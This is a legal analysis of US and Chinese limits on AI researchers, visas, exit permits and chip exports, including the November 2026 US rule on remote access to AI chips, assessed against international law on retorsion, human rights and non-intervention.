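President Trump's proclamation of 29 May 2020 bars some Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research. It applies to those who have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", which the proclamation describes as diverting foreign technology to the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began American graduate courses in science and engineering each year.

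On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader policy. The United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", and examine new applications more closely. Trump changed course two weeks later as part of a trade deal. That September he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners of any nationality.

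The visa rules of July 2026 also covered all nationalities, though with stricter limits on Chinese journalists, as Quaggin reported in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (2026). Foreign students can generally stay for as long as they comply with the terms of their visas. The new rules would have admitted most of them for no more than four years, which is less time than many doctorates take, and they would have had to apply for an extension to stay longer.

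The rules never took effect. In September a federal judge suspended them, citing potentially "catastrophic" damage to the economy and universities (Kulkarni, *Court blocks Trump's new visa rules for foreign students, journalists*, 2026). In November the judge struck them down as arbitrary and beyond the powers Congress had given the government (Rahman, *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*).

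### Why refusing entry is retorsion

The judge applied American administrative law. International law would have helped the students much less, because no customary rule obliges a state to admit foreigners. The US Supreme Court called this an accepted maxim of international law in 1892. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, accepted in 1986 that the treaty gives foreigners no general right to enter or live in a country.

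A government can refuse a visa without giving a reason, so lawyers often cite visa refusals as an example of retorsion. A treaty can limit this freedom. For instance, World Trade Organization members have promised to admit some foreigners who supply services, but these promises do not entitle anyone to look for a job.

China claims the same freedom. Article 5 of its 2026 exit and entry rules requires officials to enforce entry bans on foreigners on the government's sanctions lists. Since both governments openly refuse entry for political reasons, neither can easily argue that customary law forbids it.

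### Forbidding Americans to help Chinese chip makers

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The same rules require a "US person" to get a licence before supporting chip production at a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. Advanced chips included processors made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and memory chips had separate thresholds. US persons include American companies, American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States. Servicing a machine counts as support, even if the machine is outside American export controls.

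Within a week the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that print circuits on chips, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later the department exempted most individuals who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries. Among individuals, the rule now mainly affects those who work for Chinese companies.

In May 2025 the department issued guidance that US persons may need a licence to help train an AI model for a company based in China if they know that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This does not stop an American engineer from improving a Chinese company's AI shopping assistant, for example. The restriction on chips is much broader, because it applies to a factory's advanced production whoever the customers are.

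A state may generally regulate its own nationals abroad, so the rule has a firmer legal basis than the 1982 ban on sales of pipeline equipment by French companies. That basis is weaker for an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, works in Shanghai and holds an American residence permit. The United States could answer that it may attach conditions to the permit, and that the engineer can give the permit up.

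### China's exit limits on AI staff

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, senior officials and executives of state companies. By May 2026, some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also needed official approval to go abroad, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some had previously only had to report their travel plans. A longer version of the story, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, adds that officials choose people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. The number of people affected is unknown.

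By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval for trips, even short ones, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). This is not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone on the list.

China's new exit and entry rules, issued on 31 July, took effect on 15 September. Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for such a ban, whereas a citizen who has endangered national security while abroad faces a ban of six months to three years. Article 6 normally requires officials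 to give the person written reasons, but they can withhold notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might learn of a ban only at the airport.

China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But a Taiwanese official quoted in Reuters' *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026) argued that the rules "legalise" border practices that previously had no legal basis, and worried about Taiwanese who work in technology.

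The new rules do not obviously authorise the approval system for AI staff. In *841 号令深度解读*, a law firm's analysis, 宋 and 管 (2026) note that the rules create no general duty to get approval before leaving the country. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control organisation, reads Article 4 more broadly in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), as a clear basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk. But the clause on technology requires a breach of the rules, and wanting to attend a conference is not a breach. China's 2012 law on exit and entry is a more likely basis, since it lets the government stop anyone who may endanger national security from leaving.

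### Human rights limits on controlling movement

Whether human rights law restrains these policies depends partly on which treaties each government has accepted.

| Rule | Treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may leave any country, including their own | Civil and political rights, Article 12 | Bound | Signed in 1998 but never ratified |
| A state must decide individually before expelling a foreigner who is lawfully present | Civil and political rights, Article 13 | Bound | Signed in 1998 but never ratified |
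| No racial discrimination | 1965 convention | Bound | Bound |

A state may restrict the right to leave by law, but only if the restriction is proportionate and necessary for national security or certain other reasons. In 1999 the Human Rights Committee said that a state may not refuse someone permission to leave merely because that person knows state secrets, an example that closely fits AI staff.

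The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in 2006 to the case of Bartik, a former employee of a Russian rocket design bureau. Russia had refused him a passport because of the secrets he had learned there. The court found a violation, partly because he could have passed on those secrets without leaving the country.

China could answer that AI expertise is different from a secret document. Much of it is skill, such as knowing why a training run is failing, which an engineer cannot easily put in an email but can take to a new employer. This is true, but the same argument would let a government stop any skilled worker, such as a surgeon, from leaving the country.

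By these standards, a temporary ban on someone who has illegally exported technology is fairly easy to defend. An indefinite ban without notice is harder to defend because the person cannot challenge it. Requiring people who have broken no rule to get approval is harder still. Extending that requirement to their children, who have no technology to leak, is the hardest to justify.

China, however, has signed but not ratified the treaty that protects the right to leave, and signing obliges it only not to defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also includes the right, but it is not a treaty, and enough governments have restricted exit that the right's status in customary law is debatable.

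American visa policy raises a question of racial discrimination. The 2020 proclamation applies only to Chinese citizens, but the International Court of Justice held in Qatar's case against the Emirates that the 1965 convention does not cover differences based on current citizenship. The UN committee that monitors the convention is stricter and requires such differences to have a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. Even under the Court's reading, a government may not treat people as suspects because of their ethnic origin. It would probably break the convention if it refused visas to Canadian citizens merely because their parents were Chinese.

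Unlike someone refused admission, a foreign researcher already lawfully in the United States can be expelled only after an individual decision and, unless compelling reasons of national security prevent it, a chance to object. The Human Rights Committee considers mass expulsions incompatible with this rule. Rubio's 2025 plan could have breached it if officials had removed students simply for being Chinese and working in a critical field, much as Qatar's neighbours ordered out Qataris as a group. Revoking a visa while its holder is abroad does not breach the rule.

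*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 8 July 2026) proposes an alternative to exclusion. American AI laboratories would vet their staff according to the risk each person poses, so that they could keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad while protecting national security. Individual vetting would fit the rules on discrimination and expulsion better than a ban on a whole group, but it would still be discriminatory if vetters treated Chinese ancestry as a sign of risk. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022, partly because many scientists saw it as biased against people of Chinese descent.

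### Where AI researchers have gone

If the American limits were meant to leave China short of AI researchers, they have not succeeded. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, compared where leading researchers work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the main figures:

| Share of top AI researchers working in | 2022 | 2025 |
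|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% |

These figures are shares rather than counts of people who moved, so a graduate who trains in Beijing and takes a job there raises China's share. They also do not isolate the effect of visa policy. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma described the change as both push and pull, and pointed to the strength of China's own AI industry.

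A July study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford, reported in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026), similarly argues that visa limits and export controls alone cannot close America's talent gap with China, because China now produces leading researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad. China has also drawn back others who spent years at American institutions.

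China has had less success recruiting foreign researchers. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, but the United States has about 30 Chinese AI researchers for every researcher who went from there to China, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The travel limits may make recruitment harder, since a researcher might hesitate to join a company whose staff need permission to go abroad.

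Contact can also decline without showing in the totals. A researcher at RSIS, a Singapore institute, expects elite researchers to keep moving but students and mid-career engineers to move less. He said in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "the tacit layer" stops moving, meaning knowledge that people pass on mostly by working together.

### Whether limits on people can coerce a state

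Limits on students and engineers apply to individuals, but a government can harm another country's citizens to put pressure on their government. Many governments accused China of doing this when it detained the Canadians Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor in December 2018, days after Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at the request of the United States. China denied a connection but released both men in September 2021, on the day the executive was allowed to go home. If China detained the men to press Canada to drop the extradition, the detentions come close to a textbook case of coercion under the demand test. Arbitrary detention is also unlawful in itself.

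Visas can serve the same purpose less brutally. In June 2025 Trump announced that China would supply rare earths and magnets, and that the United States would let Chinese students attend its universities in return. Rubio's announcement had become something to bargain with, whether or not he intended it. The pressure was probably still too mild to be coercive. Around 266,000 Chinese students were in the United States that academic year, but they could have studied elsewhere, and China was using its control of rare earths to press Washington at the same time.

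The 2020 proclamation contains no demand that China could meet to get the ban lifted. Under the control test, China would have to show that the ban took away its ability to carry out its own research policy. That would be very hard to show because China's share of the world's top AI researchers is growing.

China has a better argument against the US persons rule. When American engineers stopped servicing machines in Chinese chip factories, the factories lost help in running equipment they already owned, which is closer to depriving China of something it had than to withholding something new. A factory that could not operate without those engineers would be much like a power station cut off from its only source of repairs. But Chinese factories kept making chips, and the 2023 exemption let many of the engineers resume work that other export controls did not forbid.

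China's exit limits do not coerce the United States. American companies may want to hire DeepSeek's engineers, but the United States has no right to their labour, and China is not demanding anything in return for letting them travel. Only the engineers and their families have a legal complaint.

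## The November 2026 United States rule on remote access to AI chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented remote access to such chips in data centres elsewhere, especially in South-East Asia. A US rule has restricted this access since 19 November 2026. China calls the rule economic coercion, but Malaysia and the other countries that host the data centres may have a better legal complaint.

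### A licence that follows the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that those controls did not cover cloud computing. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore rent computing power to customers barred from buying the chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, but BIS acted before the bill became law.

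The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips and not the act of renting them. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. A Chinese company could not avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary's parent is in China.

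BIS decides each application on its merits. Commercial systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

A data centre may also need a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers years after it bought its chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from an American law firm, points out that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between two linked sites.

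### How many chips the threshold allows

Computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. American export rules define a chip's TPP as its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

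Nvidia's published speeds, without a shortcut that skips some of the calculations, give these figures:

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits per operation | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300, fastest version | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells the fastest B300s in racks of 72, so three full racks are enough to exceed the threshold. Fewer than 100 chips from its next generation, Rubin, would be enough.

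This is small for training an advanced model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100 and together come to about 32 million units. But a customer just under the threshold, using 8-bit operations at 40 per cent of peak speed, could still perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over six months. Above that level, the 2025 investment rules ban American investment in a Chinese AI developer whatever its systems are for. The rule therefore slows Chinese companies that rent chips abroad and makes the largest training runs impractical, but does not end their access to advanced chips.

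### Existing customers and five more countries

Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever will use them. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS chose the five countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will reach prohibited destinations. BIS suspects Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

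In *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), The Brazilian Report notes that the rule gives no specific reason for including Brazil, and suspects the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre.

The commercial effects may be large. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, and projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, though the rule did not necessarily cause every delay.

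### What the affected governments said

China replied on 17 November. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He accused the United States of interfering with normal trade and scientific co-operation between China and other countries, and of suppressing China's high-tech industries. He also said such practices went against understandings between the two governments.

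None of this alleges a breach of the non-intervention rule. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for applying American law to foreigners abroad, so this part of the complaint resembles the European protest over the Soviet pipeline. "Economic coercion" sounds closer to intervention, but Guo did not identify a demand or say which free choice the United States was trying to control. Restricting trade between companies does not by itself interfere in a state's internal affairs.

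China's complaint about jurisdiction is also awkward because China has claimed much the same power over its materials abroad that the United States now claims over American chips. In October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended that rule a month later as part of the trade truce.

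The public responses of Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil did not allege unlawful intervention either, and no such allegation by Thailand or Indonesia is known.

Singapore was the most co-operative. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would help American officials check how companies use chips and would act against businesses that used Singapore to evade the controls. He thought Singapore could manage the effect on its trade. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there.

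Malaysia's trade minister said data centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify what the rule meant for services to third parties. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that Brazil's government said it was assessing the effects. President Lula had responded much more strongly to the 2025 tariff, invoking Brazilian sovereignty within hours.

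These reactions are weak evidence that the five governments consider the rule lawful. They have had less than three weeks to study a complicated regulation. They also want to keep buying American chips, which is a good reason not to challenge the rule even if their lawyers think it is unlawful.

### Whether cutting off a customer is worse than refusing one

Ending a customer's existing access to rented chips can stop a training run or shut down a product that people use, while refusing a new customer leaves its current operations unchanged. This is a plausible reason for the law to treat termination more strictly than refusal, as domestic contract law often does.

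Customary international law makes no general distinction between old and new customers. The freedom to end trade that the International Court of Justice recognised in 1986 covers both. Breaking a private contract does not in itself breach an obligation between states. But a customer's dependence affects how much harm a cut-off does.

Such harm can follow quickly. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, in which the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns a stake of about 49 per cent. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted without notice and had cut off its access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month.

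Microsoft took away a service Nayara already had, which is depriving rather than withholding, but this was probably not intervention. The non-intervention rule binds states, and Microsoft seems to have acted on its own reading of European sanctions rather than on a government order. India objected to unilateral sanctions in general, but nobody showed that the European Union had asked Microsoft to shut down Nayara's email in order to change Indian policy. If the European Union had done so, India would have had a plausible claim, because it is free to decide whether its refineries buy Russian oil.

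Before BIS issued the remote access rule, Nvidia also acted on its own, reportedly telling its cloud partners to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A company may choose its customers this way without breaking the non-intervention rule, but the condition would be an act of the United States if the government ordered Nvidia to impose it.

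The American deadline is milder than Microsoft's suspension, though a state imposed it. Ninety days is enough for most companies to copy their data and finish a training run. It may not be enough to find another supplier, because the same rule applies to any data centre anywhere that uses advanced American chips.

Under the control test, China would also have to show that the state had lost control of a policy, not just that some companies had lost a service. If a Chinese public hospital ran its diagnostic systems on rented chips in Malaysia and could not move those systems elsewhere, ending the service would be more like disabling a power station. But most of the affected customers are probably companies developing or running commercial models. They can also use chips in China, including Chinese-made ones, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)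 ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell certain chips directly to China.

China's one useful piece of evidence is BIS's statement that the restrictions will "undermine" the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. This makes it easy to prove what the United States intended, but the intent was to limit what companies do with American chips, not to take away the Chinese government's control over its AI policy. China's case is even weaker under the demand test, because the rule includes nothing that China could do to have it lifted.

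### The European limits on AI services to Russia

In October 2025 the European Union barred European companies from providing AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. Both this ban and the United States rule deny a rival access to computing power, but the European ban is easier to defend.

The Union imposed the limits in its nineteenth package of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, which Russia has a duty to end. China, by contrast, breaks no international obligation by training a language model. BIS justifies its rule by what Chinese companies might do with advanced AI, such as helping to design weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. Some of those uses would be unlawful, but the rule applies even to companies with no connection to any of them.

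The American rule also covers Russian companies, and it could be defensible against Russia for a reason that does not apply to China. The United States would have to show that it meant to enforce Russia's existing duties, but most of the reasons in the text are different.

The European limits also control what European companies sell, and do not require a Malaysian company to stop renting out computers it has already bought. If the limits broke a World Trade Organization commitment to Russia, the Union would need a security exception or a valid countermeasure to justify them. Whether states other than the victim may take countermeasures against an invader is still disputed, but most refusals to provide services need no such justification.

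### Whether Washington is still withholding its own chips

The United States can describe the remote access rule as withholding, because the chips are American technology and a seller may attach conditions to a sale. This argument is convincing for some of the chips the rule covers, but not all.

| Chips in a foreign data centre | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Bought from the United States after the rule | Withholding, on a condition known in advance |
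| Designed by an American company, made abroad and bought after the rule | Mostly withholding, but the claim to jurisdiction is weaker |
| Bought before the rule, with no condition on renting | Depriving, if American law prevents the owner from renting to Chinese customers |

A Malaysian company that buys Nvidia chips now knows that it may need permission to rent them to Chinese customers. If the United States had refused to sell it the chips, those customers could not have rented them. Requiring permission therefore leaves China no worse off than refusing to export the chips, which the United States is normally free to do.

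Most advanced Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, and some never enter the United States. The European Community argued in 1982 that a French rotor built with American technology was not therefore American, and Malaysia could make the same argument about a Taiwanese chip. The argument is stronger when one Malaysian company resells the chips to another than when Nvidia sells them, because a state may regulate its own companies' business abroad.

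The United States is adding a condition after the sale to chips bought before November 2026. Their owners could rely on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that the controls did not cover cloud computing. During the pipeline dispute, American lawyers found no apparent support in international law for similar retroactive controls on technology. A Malaysian owner who wants to serve a Chinese customer is a willing supplier in a third country, and American law now restricts their dealings, much as secondary sanctions restrict a foreign bank's dealings with Cuba.

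For services that began before the rule, the stated penalty is future export restrictions, so the United States can argue that it is only withholding new chips. The Malaysian owner is still physically able to serve the Chinese customer with its old chips if it gives up buying new ones. But a data centre that cannot replace its chips will not stay in business for long, so few owners would consider this a real choice. The threat is also meant to stop a transaction that the United States did not restrict when it sold the chips.

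Even if this counts as deprivation, China would need to show that access to these older chips was important to a state policy and that it could not replace them.

The countries where the data centres are located have a simpler objection under trade law. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members to restrict exports by licence or to treat one member's trade worse than another's. The United States would answer that the rules' security exception applies and that judges may not second-guess its decision to invoke the exception. China began a complaint about earlier American chip controls in December 2022, but there has been no ruling. A breach of trade rules would not by itself prove intervention, but it would satisfy the rights approach to coercion if the United States was also trying to control another state's free choice.

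### Pressure on the countries with the data centres

The United States demands that governments of the countries with the data centres help prevent evasion of the rule on their own territory. BIS writes that it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider consequences for them, including restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status under American export controls.

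A government is ordinarily free to decide whether its officials enforce another country's export law, as Singapore's prime minister implied, and whether local data centres may serve Chinese customers. But the trade agreement Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 included a commitment to co-operate on export controls. If that commitment is binding, the United States may press Malaysia to honour it. Showing that it signed under economic pressure would not be enough to release Malaysia, because states at the 1969 Vienna conference rejected a rule that would have invalidated treaties on that ground.

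The rule can be compared with the campaign the United States began in 2018 to persuade its allies to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. In March 2019 the American ambassador in Berlin warned the German government in a letter that the United States might share less intelligence with Germany if Huawei took part in its 5G network. A country's choice of who supplies its telephone network is plainly within its reserved domain, and the American demand was unusually clear.

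The threatened harm was harder to call coercive. The United States probably had no legal duty to share the intelligence, so withholding it would have been retorsion by ordinary standards. Losing warnings about terrorist attacks could have been serious, but the letter did not specify how much Germany would lose. Germany and its network operators agreed only in 2024 to remove Chinese components from the core of the 5G network by the end of 2026.

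In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in its network. In May the United States restricted foreign factories from making chips for Huawei with American technology. Britain reversed its decision in July, explaining that the restrictions had made Huawei's future supplies less reliable. By restricting factories in other countries, the United States had made Huawei a worse choice for Britain. Britain could still have chosen Huawei, so the restrictions would probably not meet the control test.

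The demand in the remote access rule is vaguer than the one over Huawei. A country could avoid "tolerating evasion" in several ways, and Washington has not told Malaysia to exclude Chinese companies. But the threatened import restrictions could do far more damage than a cut in intelligence sharing. The United States bought about 13 per cent of Malaysia's exports in 2024, mostly goods unrelated to Chinese AI. Such restrictions might also break World Trade Organization commitments, whereas the United States probably broke no promise by threatening to share less intelligence.

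Malaysia's response so far does not suggest that it has lost its freedom to decide. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia could accept a requirement that American companies send the chips they make there only to the United States (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). That requirement was under negotiation and is separate from the remote access rule. Anwar said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry, but he refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

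In context, Anwar's "no other choice" meant that Malaysia needed American investment and had to accept what came with it, though some lawyers define coercion in similar language. Countries are often in that position when they want something only another country can supply, and calling every such bargain coercive would make most trade agreements suspect. Anwar's refusal to exclude Chinese investors also suggests he thought Malaysia could still turn down part of what Washington might ask.

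The claim would become much stronger if the United States carried out its threat. Suppose a Malaysian company kept renting its older chips to a Chinese customer, the Malaysian government declined to stop it, and the United States restricted imports of Malaysian furniture and rubber gloves until it did. Unless Malaysia had promised to enforce the American rule, the United States would be harming unrelated Malaysian trade to control a decision that Malaysia was free to make.

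## A combined package meant to stop a rival's AI programme

The United States uses separate rules to limit the money, people and computing power that reach Chinese AI companies, and China would struggle to show that any one of these rules is prohibited intervention. A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI programme could impose all three kinds of limit together. The combination would do more damage and make the government's purpose harder to deny.

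### One package in four versions

Suppose state A has the leading chip designers and the richest investors. On a single day, it bans its citizens from investing in state B's AI companies, refuses visas to B's AI researchers, forbids its own engineers to work for those companies, and stops selling or renting them advanced chips. B also makes chips, but they are slower and fewer.

A could impose this package without demanding anything of B, or promise to lift it once B stops training its largest models. A could instead demand only that B obey a treaty limit on training that B has accepted. Or A could demand nothing of B but threaten a third state, C, with the same measures unless C also adopts the package against B.

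If A has promised neither B nor C anything about trade, investment or visas, and restricts only its own territory, citizens and companies, the only obligation it could be breaking in any version is the duty not to intervene. Whether it breaks that duty depends on whether the target is free to decide the matter and whether the pressure is coercive. The answer on coercion depends on the test used: the closed list of force and support for rebels, the threshold of pressure comparable to force, the demand test or the control test.

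| What A does | Is the target free to decide? | Coercive on the closed list? | Comparable to force? | Coercive under the demand test? | Coercive under the control test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no demand | Yes | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Asks B to stop training its largest models | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes, if the harm is severe | Probably not |
| Asks B to obey its treaty limit | No, so this is not intervention | No | Probably not | Yes, if the harm is severe | Probably not |
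| Threatens C (B's claim) | Yes | No | Probably not | No | Possibly |
| Threatens C (C's claim) | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes, if the harm is severe | Probably not |

Under the closed list, no part of the package is prohibited intervention, because A uses no force and arms nobody. The package probably also falls short of pressure comparable to force. B's future models will be worse, but its existing ones still run and nobody goes without food or electricity. This assessment would change if B's hospitals or power grid relied on chips rented from A and lost access to them overnight.

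A could weaken its case by stressing how much is at stake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that possessing advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power. If A imposes the package because it believes this, it can hardly call the harm trivial. A's best answer is that future weakness differs from the damage that force does, since otherwise refusing to sell fighter jets would also be comparable to force.

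The demand test gives A a bad incentive. A package that B can end by changing its policy may be unlawful, while a permanent one probably isn't, although it harms B more. A's lawyers would therefore advise A not to state a demand. That might not be enough, because a court could infer a demand if A had lifted the same measures for another country that stopped training large models.

If A asks B to stop, A might argue that B was never free to train such models. Customary law requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states, but this duty usually lets the state choose its own precautions. A could press B to take reasonable care in testing and securing its models, but a demand to stop all large training runs would exceed what the duty requires unless no lesser precaution would be enough.

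A might instead admit to intervention and plead necessity, a defence for a state facing a "grave and imminent peril" that it can avert in no other way. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent, but only if it was certain and inevitable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. A risk of that size is a very good reason for a government to act, but it is far from certainty. A state also cannot use the defence if it contributed to the danger, as A would have done if it was training similar models itself.

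If B has accepted a treaty limit, even severe pressure to obey it does not intrude on a free choice, provided A asks for no more than the treaty requires. If the treaty caps training runs at a certain size and A demands a cap ten times lower, B is free to refuse the further reduction. B would also regain its freedom to choose if it lawfully withdrew from the treaty, and A could then no longer claim to be enforcing the treaty.

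A's threat against C gives C a claim of its own, as the American tariff threat over Cuban oil did for Mexico. B's claim is less direct because A has asked B for nothing. But C was willing to supply B, and A has moved from withholding its own chips to depriving B of C's. If C was B's last good alternative and B's AI policy could not continue without it, the control test might be met. If C had instead joined A willingly, the two states would only be withholding their own chips.

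### Whether lawful acts can be unlawful together

In 1986 Nicaragua argued that American economic measures together amounted to intervention even if some were lawful individually, and the International Court of Justice rejected this without giving reasons. The argument needs a reasoned answer, particularly for a package like A's.

Under Article 15 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, a series of acts can amount to a single breach, but only if the law defines the acts "in aggregate as wrongful". The examples in its commentary are genocide, apartheid and systematic discrimination, which are all patterns of conduct. The ban on intervention is not obviously a rule of that kind. However, the 1970 Declaration uses the plural "measures" without specifying that each one must be coercive by itself.

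Under English harassment law, one unwelcome telephone call is normally legal, but a long series of them may be a crime because their combined effect matters. Coercion works the same way if it depends on severity. A target that could tolerate losing any one of investment, foreign researchers and chips may not be able to tolerate losing all three.

The three limits may also do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, because the full package closes off many of the substitutes B could use if A imposed only one. If A bans only investment, for example, B's government can pay for the chips, and if A bans only chips, B's companies can recruit people who know how to get more out of the ones they have.

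This helps B most under the demand test, once A has made a demand. It helps much less under the control test, because A is still withholding only what belongs to it, and three refusals to supply do not amount to a taking. It would not help under the closed list or under Helal's approach, which treats a campaign as a composite breach only if at least one part of it is unlawful.

Assessing measures together makes the law less certain. Under Article 15 a composite breach runs from the first act in the series, so a visa rule that was lawful when A adopted it could become part of a breach years later, when A added a chip ban. A court could limit this uncertainty by combining only measures that have the same target and a common purpose. A government that keeps adding measures for one purpose can reasonably be expected to keep track of their combined effect.

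A's purpose would be easy to prove because it imposed all its measures on one day. China would find it harder to prove the purpose of the American measures, which two presidents and Congress adopted over six years for reasons that included espionage, weapons and trade bargaining. The newest restrictions look more co-ordinated. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and American AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. But steps the companies took on their own initiative are not acts of the United States.

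### Proposals to stop a rival's AI programme

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes restraining rival powers mainly through sabotage rather than economic pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance by secretly sabotaging its training runs, then by launching open cyberattacks on its data centres and, as a last resort, bombing them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

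They give economic limits a smaller role. They would tighten export controls to stop chip smuggling, including to China, but mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. They would also encourage China to guard its own chips as carefully as nuclear material. They oppose the mass removal of Chinese researchers from American AI companies, because those researchers would take their skills abroad. So they would reject much of A's limit on people on practical grounds.

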